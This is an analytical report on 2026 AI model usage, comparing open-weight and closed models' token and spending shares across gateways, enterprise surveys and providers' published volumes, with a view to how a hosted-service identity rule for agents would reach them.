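The average request to Kimi K3 was about twelve times as long as the average request to its predecessor, K2.5, and by the end of July it was as long as the average request to Opus 4.8. K3's daily volume tripled between its first week and the last week of the month. Use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, so nearly all of K3's traffic was new to Moonshot. GLM 5.2's daily volume had grown about fiftyfold in the two weeks after its launch.

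Customers also paid much more for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 than for earlier open-weight models. Vercel puts their price per token at more than eleven times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's cheapest model costs a sixteenth of the gateway average, so the two models together must average at least about 70% of it. That is roughly the price of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, so price no longer explains why a customer would choose them over every closed model. They also compete on quality. By September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general test index, at 60% of the price.

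More than 90% of July's growth in open-weight spending went to Moonshot and Z.ai. The combined share of the four largest American developers fell to 89%, after at least six months at 93% or higher. Google accounted for most of that fall, while Anthropic's share rose from 61% to 65%. Customers had begun paying to use GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 for serious agent work, but there was no sign yet that this was taking revenue from Anthropic, which earned the most.

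### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model about twice as expensive per token as its later Opus 5. Within four days, Vercel's gateway was handling 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Opus 4.8. A US export-control directive covering the model took effect on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

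Daily volume then returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the same work came back with different customers, but the figures only weakly support that. Since nearly all the teams were new, much of the work was probably new too. The match in volume may be a coincidence, especially as the earlier level comes from only a few days of trials after a launch.

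Vercel doesn't report where the first users went during the suspension. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but its share of tokens stayed at 32%. Open-weight models gained share that month, and GLM 5.2 became available on 16 June, four days into the suspension. Some teams may have moved to it, but they could equally have gone back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

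Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8, but its share dropped to 4.9% in August. According to Kitson, nine in ten teams using it cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5, a cheaper model from the same developer, than to any other model. Opus 5's lower price reduced Fable 5's use for longer than a government order had.

The order worked because Anthropic had never released the weights, so it could stop nearly everyone from using the model at once. A government could also require identity checks where Anthropic controls access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people who downloaded them in the first three days could have kept running the model throughout the suspension.

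### Spending as a proxy for consequential work

A rule that bound every hosted service would cover all of Vercel's traffic. A rule that bound American companies but not the four Chinese developers' own services would cover roughly 44% of August's traffic by tokens and 86% by spending. The spending figure is the better guide if spending shows where the important work is done. If the rule also bound Vercel itself, it could also reach the rest of the traffic, because Vercel has an account for every team.

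Vercel argues that it does, because customers pay more per token when a wrong answer would do more harm. A person can quickly correct a personal assistant's mistake, but an error in a company's accounts can have legal or financial consequences. Customers on the gateway can also change models by editing one line, so those who use an expensive model could easily switch to a cheaper one. Teams that make more than ten million requests a month use 35 different models on average. In July, three-quarters of the larger teams moved at least a tenth of their tokens from one model to another.

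PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, argues that failed attempts add to the cost of a finished task. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, a model needs 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by p. A model at a quarter of the price therefore costs more overall once it needs more than four times as many attempts. PitchBook's own example, three attempts at a quarter of the price, would still be cheaper. PitchBook also points out that failures are not independent, because a model that misreads a task will probably misread it again. Retrying then doesn't help, and paying for a better model may be the only way to get the work done.

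But retries alone can't explain the prices in coding. If attempts are the same length, a model that costs 30 times as much per token would have to succeed 30 times as often for fewer retries to make up the difference. Customers must be paying for something else, such as avoiding mistakes that they wouldn't notice, and those mistakes need not be very costly. PitchBook's typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which would cost about 1.2 cents at V4 Flash's launch price and 35 cents at 30 times that price. If the expensive model prevents one failure in every twenty tasks (an invented rate), it is worth the extra 34 cents whenever a failure would cost more than about $7. High spending can therefore show that a task isn't trivial, but not whether a mistake would cost $10 or $10 million.

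Prices also depend on factors unrelated to the task. In July, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers. Part of that difference is margin, and part is because Anthropic has no model at the bottom of the market. When a team uses Claude for an easy task because it already uses Claude for hard ones, the easy task looks more important in the spending figures. When a team moved unchanged work from Fable 5 to Opus 5, that work counted for about half as much in those figures.

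Habit is harder to assess. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports Vercel data from November showing that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Customers evidently change models readily, but they may still stay with the same company out of habit. The teams that left Fable 5 for Opus 5 count as switching models even though they stayed with Anthropic, and Anthropic received at least 61% of the gateway's spending in every month from December to August.

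Work done with cheap models may still be important. *Open Source Is Winning the Token War*, from the State of AI, summarises the view of Jesse Zhang, chief executive of Decagon, which sells customer-service agents. He says that companies move their AI systems to lighter, cheaper models as the systems mature, and that Decagon has done so. Under this pattern, a company would use an expensive model while working out how to do a task and a cheap one once the task was routine, and routine tasks such as payroll can matter a great deal.

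Payment data from outside the gateway show the same movement towards cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. If businesses' work did not become less important over that month, spending is an unstable measure of its importance.

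The most serious weakness of using spending data to design an identity rule is that spending reflects how much a mistake would hurt the customer but leaves out the harm an agent could do to others. A fraudster whose agent sends thousands of messages loses almost nothing when one fails, so he has a strong incentive to use the cheapest model that works, however much his victims stand to lose. Spending is a fair but rough guide to where businesses do the work they care about, and a poor guide to where the most harmful agents run.

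## Enterprise data from Databricks and Menlo Ventures

OpenRouter's and Vercel's customers are mainly software developers, and many large companies buy their models elsewhere. Databricks and Menlo Ventures cover those companies better. Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, counts the tokens that pass through its gateway. Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm, surveys the people at large companies who decide which AI to buy. In autumn 2026, open-weight models made up 31% of the tokens Databricks counted, and Menlo estimated their share at 19%, but neither figure measures self-hosting.

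### Databricks' gateway

Databricks' AI Index, released on 16 November 2026, draws on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations that use Unity Gateway, the company's routing service, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, then settled at around 31% (30.9% in early November) while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. The timing doesn't prove that the price cuts stopped the growth, but cheap closed models do compete well. In Databricks' own coding test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 89.1% of tasks, but Luna cost 5 cents a task and Opus cost $1.62.

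Databricks classes GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and the open models from OpenAI and Google as open-weight, a wider list than Vercel's four Chinese developers. But it calculates the open-weight share from a narrower set of traffic, counting only requests to models that Databricks hosts, which include Claude and GPT. Unity Gateway also passes requests on to outside companies. If a company uses the gateway to reach Anthropic's own service, those tokens appear in the index's charts of individual developers but are left out of the 30.9% calculation.

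The growth therefore shows companies changing models while staying on a hosted service. For example, Databricks offers Kimi K3 inside what it calls the customer's "secure Databricks perimeter". A company that switches from Claude to K3 there keeps the same account and host. In the coverage formula, its tokens move from closed models at a cloud partner to open-weight models at a third-party host, and the self-hosted share doesn't change. Databricks could attach an identity to the agent before and after the switch, but it promises not to retain customers' data, which could limit what an investigator can later recover about the agent's actions.

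In the same index, the share of companies on the gateway that had used only one model developer fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November. Databricks counts every developer a company has used since 20 July, even if the company tried it only once. A company can therefore leave the single-developer group but never rejoin it, so the share would probably have fallen even if companies' habits had stayed the same.

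Databricks earns money from hosting open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. But its index counts real traffic, which makes it better evidence than executives' recollections of what their companies use.

### Menlo's surveys and market model

Menlo has published four estimates of open models' share of enterprise use. It calls these models "open-source", but they include open-weight models such as Llama and Kimi.

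| Date of report | Open models' share | What Menlo said it measured |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 19% | AI workloads |
| July 2025 | 13% | AI workloads |
| December 2025 | 11% | Spending, estimated from use |
| November 2026 | 19% | Usage, with a separate figure of 4% for spending |

For the July 2025 estimate, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and startups that had raised at least $5 million. They reported what share of their AI workloads used each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications. This weighting can change the result greatly. If one company does 100 units of work, 5% of it on open models, and another does 10 units, 50% of it on open models, the simple average is 27.5% but the weighted share is about 9%.

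Menlo's December report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), applied the same method to 495 American enterprise decision-makers and checked the results against companies' published finances where possible. The polling company Morning Consult ran the 2026 survey. It questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

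These samples are small for the changes that Menlo reports. If 13% of 150 people answer yes to a simple question, the margin of error is about five points either way, and Menlo's is probably wider because it weights responses by scale. The decline during 2025 could be partly noise, but it could also be real, since Meta's Llama, then the most widely used open model in large companies, had fallen behind.

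A few very large users may determine the result. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that Menlo's 2026 respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending, and that the average company spent 2.5 times what it had planned while the median company spent only 1.2 times. Spending is even more concentrated in payment data. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 1% of the businesses using Ramp, a corporate spending platform, accounted for 80% of what all Ramp businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic. If Menlo's sample were that concentrated, four respondents would account for 80% of the weight, and one of them could raise the open share by ten points by moving half its work from Claude to Kimi. Menlo's sample is probably less concentrated, because it leaves out the smallest businesses.

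It is also unclear whether the 11% measures usage or spending. Tully and colleagues described their percentages as approximate shares of dollars spent. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives 11% as open models' share of usage a year earlier and reports a separate spending share of 6% for that time. The 11% probably measures usage, because it came from answers about workloads.

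Menlo's 2026 figures do fit together. It puts the average price of a million tokens at $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, so with 19% of tokens, open models' share of spending should be

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04

The growth rates also agree. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that open-model tokens grew 22.5-fold in a year and closed-model tokens 12.1-fold, which would raise an 11% open-model share to 19%. This agreement is weak evidence, because Menlo presumably calculated some of these numbers from the others. Ramp's payment data, a partial outside check, show that its customers paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, while Menlo's figures imply 59 cents.

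Open models became much cheaper, so their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% even as their share of tokens rose. The earlier shares imply that a token from an open model cost about half as much as one from a closed model in 2025. By September 2026, it cost less than a fifth as much.

Menlo estimates open-model use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. Based on OpenRouter figures in the same report, that whole platform handles about 700 trillion a month, a quarter as much. If Menlo's estimate is roughly right, most enterprise use of open models does not go through OpenRouter.

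### Menlo's stake in Anthropic

Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and marks them with asterisks in its reports. The web page for its 2026 report has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. In that report, Menlo puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs (the services through which software sends requests to models) at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier.

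In January, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) published a survey by the venture firm a16z of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. According to The Decoder, the survey put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%, compared with 27% in Menlo's estimate from about the same time. Later evidence supports Menlo's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI. Anthropic had 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, and Kharazian found that slightly more businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI in October.

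Menlo's investments could bias its figure for open models in either direction. A low share makes Anthropic look stronger, while a high share may help OpenRouter, which sells access to both open and closed models but probably gets most of its traffic from open-weight ones. The twofold disagreement over OpenAI is a better guide to how wrong such surveys can be.

Menlo's share for open models also covers all enterprise use, and Menlo gives no separate figure for agents. Tully and colleagues found in late 2025 that only 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments were agents that planned, acted and adapted to the results. For 2026, Menlo uses OpenRouter's figure for agents' share of tokens, which comes from a very different group of customers.

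### What developers say about using and running open models

Mozilla and SlashData, a company that surveys software developers, asked developers about their own use in 2026. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. The survey counts people, so a developer who tries an open model occasionally counts as much as one who runs agents on it all day. Its results therefore don't necessarily conflict with Menlo's 19%.

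If every developer used the same number of tokens, and those who used both kinds of model sent a fraction f of theirs to open models, the open share of tokens would be 0.29 + 0.5f, which lies between 29% and 79%. For the share to be as low as 19%, developers who use closed models must use more tokens than those who use only open ones. If f is 0.1 and each of them uses 2.8 times as many, the share is 19%. Real differences in use are far larger. The top 1% of companies in Ramp's data spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends about $16.

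Counting customers can also understate activity. In June, one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used open-weight models, but those models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens.

Mozilla found that open models reach everyday use in real products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The gap was no smaller at larger companies, which have more money and staff, so Mozilla blames poor tools rather than small budgets. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it would not have wanted this result.

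In a survey of 1,411 developers, infrastructure cost was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. Maintenance and updates troubled 24%, and deployment, hosting or scaling troubled 23%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers who had stopped using open models differed from those who stayed mainly in complaining more about operations, and were no more likely to mention cost or compliance. Those who stay seem to put up with the cost, while the work of keeping a model running seems to drive others away.

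People who run the weights themselves do most of that work, since customers of Fireworks or Databricks pay the host to do it. The survey's headline numbers combine self-hosters with people who use open models through a service, so they don't show how many of those who left had been self-hosting. But the complaints suggest that self-hosters are more likely to leave than the 79% figure implies.

### Surveys of where companies run their models

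No 2026 survey seems to have asked companies directly how much of their open-weight use runs on their own hardware and how much they buy as a service. The closest is VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey of 102 people, most or all of whom worked at or consulted for organisations with at least 100 employees. Respondents said whether their organisation expected to take on "a new, additional or replacement AI compute platform" within a year, and those expecting to do so named the platforms under consideration.

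Of the 62 respondents who were planning a purchase and named a platform, five (8%) were considering a cluster of graphics processors on their own premises or in rented data-centre space, and three (5%) were considering an open-source system that the company manages itself. These groups may overlap because respondents could choose several answers. By comparison, 31% were considering Google Cloud and 29% OpenAI.

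The survey has other problems as a measure of self-hosting. It asks about plans for new purchases, so it misses companies that are content with the hardware they already have. Its categories don't separate hosted services from self-hosting, the distinction that matters for identity. A company considering Google Cloud might want to buy Gemini as a service, or to self-host by renting processors and loading its own weights. The same is true of CoreWeave and the other specialised AI clouds, which 18% were considering.

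Even a better question might not get reliable answers. VentureBeat found that 27% of respondents didn't know, or couldn't say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. Menlo partly avoids this problem by asking about named models and classifying them itself, but that doesn't work when a company buys a finished product without knowing which model it uses. For example, Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, and its customers may not know that.

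Payment records give a rough count of the companies that buy open-weight models as a service. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp customers that spend on AI paid a platform that serves open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January. The figure leaves out self-hosting and companies that get the same models through Databricks or a large cloud company, where the charge is part of a bigger bill.

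Menlo found that 10% of companies building AI products in 2026 trained an existing model further to suit their own needs, up from 6% in 2025, according to 观察者网. These companies have a clear reason to hold the weights themselves, yet 91% of them relied on outside partners, so less than 1% of all the builders did this work alone. A partner that helps with training may not run the finished model, but companies that depend this much on outside help are unlikely to self-host much.

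Trade reporting also suggests that self-hosting is uncommon. Kulp (2026) wrote in August, in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that open-weight models of any kind were far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries. The chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients often asked about these models but that he didn't yet see them in use at scale. Regulated companies have the strongest reasons to keep data on their own machines, so self-hosting is probably more common among them.

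### Which differences are real

| Source and date in 2026 | What was counted | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November | Tokens on its gateway | About two-thirds |
| Vercel, August | Tokens on its gateway | 56% |
| Databricks, November | Tokens sent to models it hosts | 31% |
| Menlo Ventures, September | Enterprise tokens, estimated | 19% |
| Vercel, August | Spending on its gateway, at list prices | 14% |
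| Menlo Ventures, September | Enterprise spending, estimated | 4% |

The gap between Databricks' and Menlo's figures could come entirely from what each one counts. In September, when Menlo ran its survey, open-weight models had about 33% of the tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts. If the same companies also used closed models elsewhere, with three-quarters as many tokens as they sent to Databricks-hosted models, the open-weight share of all their tokens would be 0.33 ÷ 1.75, or 19%. That much outside use is plausible, given how many companies have direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic.

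The gap between Menlo and the developer gateways is probably real. Developers on OpenRouter and Vercel can change models by editing a line, while a large company may need its lawyers and security staff to approve a new one. Price differences don't explain the gap, since tokens from open models cost 0.19 times as much as other tokens in Menlo's estimate and only 0.13 times as much on Vercel's gateway in August. At Menlo's prices, Vercel's 56% of tokens would have made up about 19% of spending, more than the 14% Vercel reported. Menlo's 4% is low because large companies send fewer tokens to open models.

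Menlo's survey and traffic counts from three separate gateways all show that open-weight model use grew during 2026. This growth mostly adds to closed-model use rather than replacing it. Menlo estimates that closed-model tokens grew twelvefold, and *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) found companies giving routine tasks to cheaper models while keeping the expensive ones for harder work.

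Menlo's open-model share was 19% in both 2024 and 2026, but companies now use different models. In late 2025 Llama still led, and Chinese models made up about a tenth of enterprise open-model use. A year later Chinese models received 89% of open-model spending, with Kimi alone at 61% and Llama at 7%. When Databricks or Fireworks runs Kimi, the customer pays the American host, although 观察者网's headline describes the spending as money paid to Chinese AI. In mid-2025 Menlo had blamed the low open share partly on the difficulty of deploying the models and on companies' reluctance to use Chinese services, and an American host removes both obstacles.

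The change of models probably reduced self-hosting's share of enterprise open-model use, because Kimi K3 is unusually large and few companies have the hardware to run it. Even if every open-model token in Menlo's estimate were self-hosted, hosted services would still process 81% of enterprise tokens, and the true figure is almost certainly higher. The main doubt is whether Menlo's respondents included models running on their own servers, because Menlo's 2025 method based the shares on API use.

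## Traffic at the large services that gateways do not see

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens a week in November 2026, or 30 trillion a day, and Vercel's gateway adds at most a few trillion a day. Google's service for developers alone handles about 46 trillion a day. All hosted models together probably process between 500 trillion and 1,200 trillion tokens a day, so OpenRouter handles roughly 3–6% of the total. The range is wide because companies count different things and because Anthropic, one of the largest providers, doesn't seem to publish a token total.

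### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

The smaller of the two totals Google reports covers requests that customers' software sends directly to Google's own models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts it at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) labels this traffic "1P", for first-party, so the total excludes Claude and the other outside models that Google Cloud sells.

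The larger total covers all of Google's products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in about May 2026 that it was processing 3,200 trillion tokens a month, or 105 trillion a day. Its model APIs were then handling 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably comes from AI answers in Search and from the Gemini app, which has since passed a billion monthly users. A search summary isn't an agent, so the API total is the better one to compare with gateway traffic.

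Both totals go out of date quickly. The API traffic was 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025, according to Tunguz, so it grew about 4.6-fold in a year. The all-product total rose by 250 trillion tokens a month between May and July 2025 and then by only 107 trillion a month, which led Tunguz to wonder in October whether Google's growth was slowing. But between October and the following May, the total rose by an average of about 270 trillion a month.

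OpenAI (2025) reported that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), that Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This implies that OpenAI's API was processing about 20 trillion tokens a day then.

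*OpenAI Codex Hits 3 Million Weekly Users*, a web page from the spring, reports that OpenAI's coding agent alone handles 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day. That is so close to the figure for the whole API that it is probably the API's total, misattributed to Codex. Neither figure appears to include ChatGPT, which already had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Microsoft's figures are the oldest. Its Azure model service processed 100 trillion tokens between January and March 2025, or 1.1 trillion a day. Tunguz reported that in early 2026 more than 250 Microsoft customers were on course to use over a trillion tokens each in a year. Counting each customer at one trillion gives a minimum of 0.7 trillion a day, which excludes any use above that level and all use by other customers.

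None of these totals separates cached input, which could be a large part of agent traffic. If one company counts it and another doesn't, their totals could differ severalfold for the same work.

### ByteDance and the totals for China

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reports the largest volume of any single company here. Its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion in May 2024, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). They had passed 120 trillion only at the start of April. ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private, so the largest Chinese service by volume is closed, although Chinese models on OpenRouter are mostly open-weight.

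Most of this traffic probably isn't developers' agents. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) attributes the growth to programming, agents and video generation, but its count of tokens that Chinese cloud companies sell to outside customers is much smaller. Customers used 1,944 trillion tokens on public clouds in China in 2025, or 5.3 trillion a day. ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, had 49.5% of that, or 2.6 trillion a day.

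Doubao's total grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so it was at most 18 trillion a day in June 2025. Sales through the public cloud were therefore roughly a seventh of Doubao's volume, if the two counts are comparable and June is representative of the year. The rest would be ByteDance's own apps and any other use the cloud count leaves out.

The national totals for China don't fit together:

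- **March 2026:** 140 trillion tokens a day, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, in 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).
- **June 2026:** over 175 trillion, from a research institute under China's industry ministry, in IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).
- **November 2026:** over 500 trillion, from state television, in 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

The national total for June is smaller than ByteDance's total for the same month. Either the institute left out some of ByteDance's traffic, perhaps its internal use, or ByteDance counts tokens that the institute doesn't. The November figure had already appeared in late August, under the same headline, in 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. That would mean national volume almost tripled in about two months. Doubao grew by only half between early April and late June, so a wider definition probably explains some of the jump.

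A more recent figure covers only Jiangsu province, where users processed over 450 trillion tokens in October, or about 15 trillion a day, according to 钛媒体's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿*. That was 30% more than in September. If national use grew at that rate after August, it would have passed 1,000 trillion tokens a day by mid-November. But Jiangsu produces about a tenth of China's economic output, and 15 trillion tokens a day is only 3% of the national figure of 500 trillion, so the provincial and national counts may not measure the same thing.

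### Fireworks and the other hosts of open-weight models

In November Lambert tried to estimate how much traffic open-weight models get through the companies that host them, and whether it is "a rounding error" compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He used three American hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together, as indicators. He had seen no comparable figures from Amazon or Microsoft, but he thinks the three startups are a more sensitive guide because their business, unlike the cloud companies', depends on demand for open models.

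Lambert says the measurements are poor because the platforms' data are noisy, the startups' volumes are partly marketing, and public tests of the models can't reliably show which ones customers would want. A startup can also choose when to announce a total, and is more likely to do so after a good month. The totals the three hosts have announced still show close to exponential growth, even before Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June.

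Fireworks made the latest of these announcements at its first company conference, where it said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. These are open-weight models that customers have trained further. Fireworks said this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer, and Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day.

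The August figure from Cloutier and colleagues allows a rough check. If customised models have more than doubled to 40 trillion tokens, they were below 20 trillion in the summer, when Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion in all. Other traffic was therefore about 20 trillion or a little more. If that traffic also doubled, Fireworks would now be at about 80 trillion. Other traffic would have had to triple for the total to reach 100 trillion, which is possible, since open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway grew about eightfold between April and July. But somebody may have mistakenly attributed the company-wide total of 40 trillion to customised models, in which case 100 trillion is far too high.

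Even 40 trillion tokens a day is more than OpenRouter's entire traffic across open and closed models. At 100 trillion, Fireworks would process more than twice as many tokens as Google's API. Open-weight hosting is clearly not negligible in tokens, although it would look much smaller in dollars.

The customised models are also relevant to self-hosting, because even companies with their own version of a model have a host run it for them. Under a hosted-only rule, Fireworks could identify these companies but might not be able to identify the people who use their products. If a software company sells a coding agent that runs on Fireworks, only that company knows which programmer is using it.

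### Agents sold by subscription or given to consumers

Many of the most used agents connect directly to their developer's own models. A programmer who pays monthly for Claude Code or Codex logs in with an Anthropic or OpenAI account, and the requests never pass through OpenRouter. Developers publish user numbers for these products more often than token counts.

Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in March 2026, more than three times as many as before OpenAI released a new model for it in early February, according to Fortune (2026). Its weekly tokens grew fivefold over the same period, so tokens per user rose by up to two-thirds in about a month. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reported that Codex had passed 5 million weekly users by 2 June and that a fifth of them were knowledge workers. If use per user had stayed the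 same after March, the growth in users alone would have tripled Codex's traffic by June.

*豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance's office agent, Doubao Work, passed 8 million daily users on 18 November, less than three months after its launch. The service also offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, which use up a customer's allowance at different rates. OpenRouter's rankings would not include this open-weight agent traffic, even though it runs on a very large consumer service. ByteDance holds the customer's account whichever model is used.

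The same outlet reported in October that downloads of Muse, Meta's consumer agent, had passed 10 million. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published token counts for Muse or for Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Downloads are a poor substitute because they include people who tried the agent once and deleted it. A personal agent can also keep working while its owner sleeps, so a million regular Muse users might use more tokens than many millions of people who only chat.

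A rule on hosted services would cover all of these products because each company runs the model and has an account for the user. Where the company also runs the harness, the user couldn't easily remove a credential from the agent's actions.

### Estimating Anthropic's traffic from its revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). This was fourteen times its revenue of $1.16 billion for the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

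$80 billion a year is $219 million a day. Dividing that by a price per token gives a rough number of tokens, but the answer depends heavily on the price:

| Assumed price per million tokens | Basis for the price | Anthropic's tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | Menlo Ventures' average for closed models | 313 trillion |
| $1.48 | 2.2 times the average price that Ramp's customers paid in September | 148 trillion |
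| $2.00 | Anthropic's list price for text sent to Claude Sonnet 5 | 110 trillion |

The middle price uses Vercel's July data, in which Anthropic had 65% of spending and 29.8% of tokens, so its tokens cost about 2.2 times the gateway's average. Ramp's customers paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens across all companies, and multiplying that by the same ratio gives $1.48. This is probably the best of the three estimates, but it assumes that the ratio is the same among all Anthropic's customers as on a developers' gateway.

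Caching alone can change an estimate of token volume based on revenue by a factor of two. 证券时报 lists ByteDance's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro as 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. Suppose 5% of an agent's tokens are output. If the rest are new input, a million tokens cost 7.2 yuan. If 80% of all its tokens are cached input and 15% are new input, a million tokens cost about 3.4 yuan. The same revenue would then mean more than twice as many tokens.

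Revenue can also rise without any increase in work. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that the tokenizer in Claude 4.7 and later models, which divides text into tokens, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. At the same price per token, a customer would pay about 30% more for the same work. The token count would rise by the same proportion, so in this case it is no better than revenue as a measure of work.

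Falling prices have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth at about 45%. That was slow by Anthropic's standards and disappointed investors, and he attributes it partly to stronger competition from OpenAI. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell from $1.15 to 68 cents between March and September, or by about 23% a quarter. If Anthropic's average price fell equally fast, its token volume almost doubled in the third quarter.

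The link between revenue and activity is even weaker for subscriptions. A programmer who runs Claude Code all day can pay the same monthly fee as one who opens it twice a month. For free products, the link disappears. 凤凰网科技 reported that the Doubao app earns less than a million yuan a day from its more than 200 million daily users. An estimate based on revenue would miss nearly all of their activity.

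Revenue is still useful for comparing coding agents sold by model developers with the rest of that market. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on the developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all other coding products reached $10 billion. If $24 billion is an annual sum, it comes to $66 million a day. At $1.48 per million tokens, that would buy 44 trillion tokens a day, about one and a half times OpenRouter's total traffic. The true number could be higher, because heavy users of a subscription often pay less per token than API customers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Claude Code at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion in February, so most of this growth is very recent.

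### The total and the gateways' part of it

The table below combines these figures into two estimates for November 2026. One covers all hosted use, and the other covers only API and agent use, which is closer to what gateways carry. All numbers are in trillions of tokens a day.

| Service | Latest figures | All hosted use | API and agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 105 (all products, May); 46 (API, October) | 124–177 | 46 |
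| OpenAI, without ChatGPT | 20 (API, March) | 20–57 | 20–57 |
| Anthropic | None; estimated from revenue | 110–313 | 110–313 |
| Microsoft | 1.1 (Azure, first quarter of 2025) | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| China | 180 (Doubao, June); 500 (national) | 180–500 | 53 |
| Fireworks | 40 (August) | 40–100 | 40–100 |
| Total | | 475–1,163 | 270–585 |

Most of the lower numbers include no growth since the company's last report. Google's lower number adds October's API traffic to May's other traffic, and its higher number is calculated as if both grew equally fast. OpenAI's higher number continues the growth of its API between October 2025 and March 2026, and Microsoft's applies the 4.6-fold annual growth of Google's API. The 53 trillion for Chinese API use is ten times the public-cloud average for 2025, because Doubao's volume grew about tenfold in a year.

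Both totals are probably too low because they leave out ChatGPT, Meta, xAI, Baseten, Together and the open-weight models on Amazon's cloud. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't need a row because OpenRouter passes its requests to hosts that count the same tokens.

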